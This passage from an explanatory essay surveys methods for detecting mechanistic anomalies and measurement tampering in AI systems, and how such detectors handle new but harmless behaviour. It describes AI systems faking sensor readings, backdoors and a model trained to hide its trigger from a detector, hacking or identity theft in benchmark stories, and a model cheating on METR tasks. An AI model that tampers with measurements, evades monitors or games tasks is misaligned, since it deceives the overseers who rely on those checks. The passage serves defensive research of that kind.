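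They also don't measure how often the honest questions raised a flag. AUROC only compares the test questions' scores with one another, so a detector can do well on it without anyone setting a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose that easy honest questions score between 1 and 2, hard honest ones between 5 and 6, and Bob's between 9 and 10. The AUROC is a perfect 1. But an overseer who has seen only the easy questions might set the threshold at 3, which would flag every hard honest question. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that, say, 5% of trusted cases raise a false alarm, but the rate for new kinds of cases could still be different.

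Some evidence suggests this could happen. In its research update, EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for the population questions. In a middle layer, Bob-like questions were separate from Alice-like ones along the direction in which the activations varied most. Hard honest questions were well separated from easy ones along the direction with the next most variation. The researchers think this second direction may track the size of the population in the question, which they used to measure difficulty. A detector that adds up deviations in every direction would also count this harmless difference.

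The sentiment task had no such gap between easy and hard questions in the same layer, but it also had no visible gap between Alice and Bob for the detector to use.

Two tasks accidentally included a more drastic harmless change. For the science questions, the correct answer was "true" more than 99% of the time in the easy set and "false" more than 99% of the time in the hard set. The population questions had a similar reversal. Detectors on Mistral were close to chance on the science questions, which could happen if they scored every honest answer as anomalous. But they averaged 0.909 on the population questions, so the reversal alone can't explain the failure on the science questions.

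The clearest sign of false alarms comes from a result that Johnston and colleagues meant to leave out. Mistral never properly learned to treat Bob differently in modular addition, yet one activation detector still distinguished Bob-like questions from Alice-like ones with an AUROC of 0.999. The detector can hardly have been responding to a faulty method if the model wasn't using one, so it presumably picked up some trace of the names. An overseer who acted on its scores would investigate questions that the model had answered in much the usual way.

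### Right answers from Bob's rule

Bob often gives the right answer. For example, he and Alice both reject 12 + 14 = 99, Bob because he gets 36 and Alice because she gets 26. As with the fraction simplified by crossing out the sixes, the answer alone doesn't show which rule produced it.

Johnston and colleagues report separate results for questions on which the two rules agree. The best offline detector on Mistral scored 0.926 on these questions and 0.964 on those where the rules disagree. On Llama, the best detector without access to the test set scored 0.763 and 0.768, respectively. So when these detectors work, they work nearly as well on right answers as on wrong ones, which is what mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do.

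It is less clear what the detectors respond to. A model must recognise a name as Bob-like before applying Bob's rule, and a detector might respond to that step instead of the faulty arithmetic. EleutherAI looked for the parts of the network that switch between the two kinds of behaviour, and found that a connection between two very late layers appeared to play a large role on several tasks. It also considers it possible that the model computes both answers every time and selects one at the end. If so, Alice's and Bob's questions would share nearly all their computation, and only the selection would be anomalous. Christiano's example of a model that considers betrayal on every input has the same structure.

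This also makes Bob a poor test of how finely to describe a reason, because his faulty rule always comes with a special kind of name. In the vault, a new defence or a new theft might differ from an old defence without any such label.

### Shaking the weights

Keenan and colleagues avoid activations altogether, because somebody who trains a model can deliberately make bad behaviour produce normal-looking ones. Their detector asks whether a new answer depends on the same weights as trusted answers:

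1. It makes a long series of small random changes to the weights, while keeping the model close to its trained state.
2. After each change, it records the model's loss on every trusted example and on the new case. The loss measures how badly the altered model predicts the answer that the original model gave.
3. It works out how closely the losses on the new case rise and fall with the losses on each trusted example.
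4. It flags the new case if the average correlation is low.

The basic score for a new input x is the average of Corr(ℓ(z), ℓ(x)) over the trusted examples z, where ℓ is the loss and the correlation is taken as the weights vary. If a model recognises aeroplanes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detector should raise the loss on all ordinary aeroplanes together. The change should have less effect on the loss for a picture that the model classifies as an aeroplane because of a hidden pattern.

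The method did well at detecting backdoors, which are triggers trained into a model to set off a particular behaviour. In one test, a small language model insulted the user if a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. The method scored 0.982, while the best of four activation methods scored 0.761. When Keenan and colleagues trained a model to hide its trigger from an activation detector, their method scored 1.000 and the best competing method scored 0.910.

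It also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, using a trusted set that contained only Alice. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so this experiment had even less novelty of the harmless kind than the earlier ones. Several of Johnston and colleagues' detectors had already reached a perfect 1.000 on addition with harder questions.

The method may have trouble with benign novelty, judging by the argument for why it works. Some changes to the weights spoil the model's performance on trusted examples, while others, in low-curvature directions of the trusted loss, make almost no difference. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism such as a backdoor must rely mostly on changes of the second kind, because otherwise it would have damaged ordinary performance and somebody would have noticed.

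The same is true of a good mechanism that the trusted examples never use. If the trusted examples from the vault are all quiet nights, changing the weights that deal with foam won't change the forecasts for those nights, so the foam would look as unrelated to normal behaviour as a backdoor does. A night with foam might still pass if its forecast also depended heavily on the weights that represent the diamond, the light and the camera, since forecasts for quiet nights depend on those too. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger.

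Keenan and colleagues showed that unfamiliar pictures stand out. They gave photographs of house numbers to a model that had learned to sort pictures into ten other categories. The photographs formed their own groups, far from both the clean and the backdoored pictures. On a standard benchmark for this task, the method scored between 0.77 and 0.94, depending on the pictures and the variant. They count this as a success, and for a classifier it probably is, because a house number fits none of the categories and any answer would be wrong. A vault's security system differs because it may respond correctly to a robbery even if it has never encountered one before.

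In a language model with two separate triggers, the cases for each trigger formed their own cluster. Inspectors who keep a list of permitted mechanisms might therefore be able to examine a few cases from each cluster instead of every flagged case, and clear a whole cluster at once if it is harmless.

A few bad examples in the trusted training set weakened this detector without disabling it. When 1% of the trusted pictures contained the same trigger as the test pictures, the score of one version of the detector fell from 0.997 to 0.988, and at 5% it fell to 0.878. A different trigger had no effect. These results are mildly reassuring about Matolcsi's worry that a schemer may already have misbehaved in training, although a planted trigger is much simpler than a schemer.

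### New defences in a Python vault

An older benchmark from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, addresses the question more directly than any of this. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes its four datasets, one of which turns the vault into short Python programs.

Each program starts with a list, the vault, that contains a diamond object. A protector takes between one and four actions, and a robber takes between three and five. Three measurements then check whether anything in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether anything is as hard, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". If the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has overwritten the other two measurements, all three look good even though the diamond is gone.

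The researchers wrote 29 easy action templates and 76 hard ones. The trusted set uses only the easy templates, which never lead to tampering, while the untrusted set uses both. In 40% of the untrusted set's 20,000 training programs, the diamond is safe and all the measurements look good ("real positives"). In another 10%, the measurements look good but the diamond is gone ("fake positives").

Many of the real positives should therefore contain actions that never occur in the trusted set. If one of those actions saves the diamond, the program is an example of benign novelty. For instance, some actions replace the function that removes objects from the list. A protector who did this in time could stop the robber from taking anything.

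The scoring also penalizes false alarms. The detector has to rank real positives above fake ones, so a detector that rated all new programs equally suspicious would score about 0.5. None of the later experiments requires this ranking.

Roger and colleagues tried several techniques, and three of them roughly correspond to views in the debate:

- "Dirtiness probing" trains a simple classifier to tell trusted good-looking cases from untrusted ones. Like the strict view, it looks for novelty, in the hope that tampering will look newer than an honest defence.
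- "Exclusion fine-tuning" withholds some of the untrusted cases while the model learns to predict whether all the measurements look good together. The hope is that this prediction will then depend on the diamond, which the measurements share, as on the view that only the readings need a familiar reason.
- "Probing for evidence of tamper" learns from cases in which the measurements contradict each other. This is close to the test on half-finished plans, except that it uses real failures instead of deleting actions.

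On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. One passage in the paper describes their performance as close to that of a classifier trained on the true answers, but another contradicts this. Either way, a detector can do better than chance at separating new ways of keeping a diamond from new ways of faking one. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic view, but only for programs built from a fixed set of 105 templates.

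The second dataset consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit. An auditor visits the bank's website, calls the bank and studies the transactions. Looking for evidence of tampering worked best, though it was far from perfect. Exclusion fine-tuning did poorly, and some simple baselines ranked fake successes above real ones.

In these stories, "good" means only that the money is really in the account. To make the task harder, the researchers included systems that earned the money through hacking, identity theft or forgery. By the definition of the monitored outcome, these stories are still real positives and the detector should pass them, but most owners would want to know about the identity theft.

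A third dataset concerns edited pieces of text, and the improvements there were modest. The fourth contains short programs with between five and ten tests each. A function that should add two numbers but doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No method clearly beat the simplest baselines on this dataset. One reason may be that the models predicted the test results poorly. Another is that a program with an honest mistake often passes some tests and fails others, so contradictory results are not a sign of tampering.

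### What the benchmark left out

In about half of the diamond data that Roger and colleagues generated, the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have looked good without it. In the vault example, this is a night when the lock holds while old footage of the diamond covers the live picture. They kept these cases for training but removed them from the test. This was sensible because an owner can use either a diamond detector or a tampering detector to discourage tampering, and the two disagree about these cases. However, the test scores therefore don't cover nights when a good defence and a false reading occur together.

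The paper also acknowledges the weakness that Matolcsi later illustrated with the guarded cameras, and none of the four datasets tests a solution.

All the tampering came from scripts or stories, and the largest model in the main tests had seven billion parameters. No system was trying to get past the detector. Roger and colleagues expected their simple techniques to fail in some central cases and recommended testing them against systems that had learned to avoid detection.

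The Alice and Bob experiments kept the split between an easy trusted set and a harder test set, but replaced the sensors with a faulty rule. This made it easier to compare many detectors, but it also removed the new defences, so in one respect the field has gone backwards on benign novelty since 2023.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026), a theoretical paper closer to the older question, gives each quantity a true value and a measured value. In a measurement anomaly, something interferes with the measured value while the true value stays the same. In a mechanistic anomaly, something replaces the process that produces the true value, and the effects can spread to everything that depends on it. For example, if the diamond leaves the vault, the pressure plate reading and the next valuation may also change, but a fault in one camera changes only that camera's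 picture.

Xu would want to flag the first kind of anomaly and could often let the second kind pass, so a method that told them apart would support his formula. But the model in this paper treats anomalies as independent, which is reasonable when sensors break by chance and much less so when a thief makes several sensors give consistent readings.

### Correct programs that fail their tests

Outside the laboratory, unforeseen but correct solutions are most visible in software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems in which a model has to repair real code and automatic tests check the result. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about one in six problems in the whole set, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

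This result matters most to anyone who hopes to avoid false alarms by judging results alone. It is not a trial of mechanistic anomaly detection, because the tests don't examine how a model reasons. Whoever writes a test has a solution in mind, and may write the test to require details of that solution that aren't part of the problem. A program that does the job differently then fails, just as a new defence might if the owner's sensors were designed to detect a wall.

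On the strict view, the audit is a reminder that a flag should lead to an inspection. If a developer trains a model on the test results without inspecting the rejected solutions, the model learns to avoid correct solutions that the tests reject. To correct this, someone would have had to read the rejected programs, but for years the usual practice was just to report the score.

We can't convert the 59.4% into a false-alarm rate, because it is a share of problems, not solutions, and OpenAI picked problems that models tended to fail, where bad tests are most likely. We also can't tell from it how many of the rejected solutions used a new method. Some may have differed from the expected solution only in a name or a message.

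### One model and three time horizons

The opposite error, a good score for bad work, can distort a measurement just as much. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differ in how METR counted runs in which the model cheated, meaning that it passed in a way the task was not supposed to allow. METR considered none of them robust.

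An evaluator could count such a run as a failure, leave it out, or accept the passing score, and each choice should give a higher estimate than the one before. The highest estimate here is at least 23 times the lowest. The disagreement is entirely about how to treat the runs once someone has found them, so even with a perfect detector, METR would still have needed a rule for scoring flagged successes.

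The case is relevant to every view in which people make the final judgment on a flagged case, especially the strict view. It involves cheating, which a detector should catch, so it isn't evidence about benign novelty. But an evaluator who rejected every success reached by an unexpected route would also reject the honest ones, and so underestimate the model's ability.
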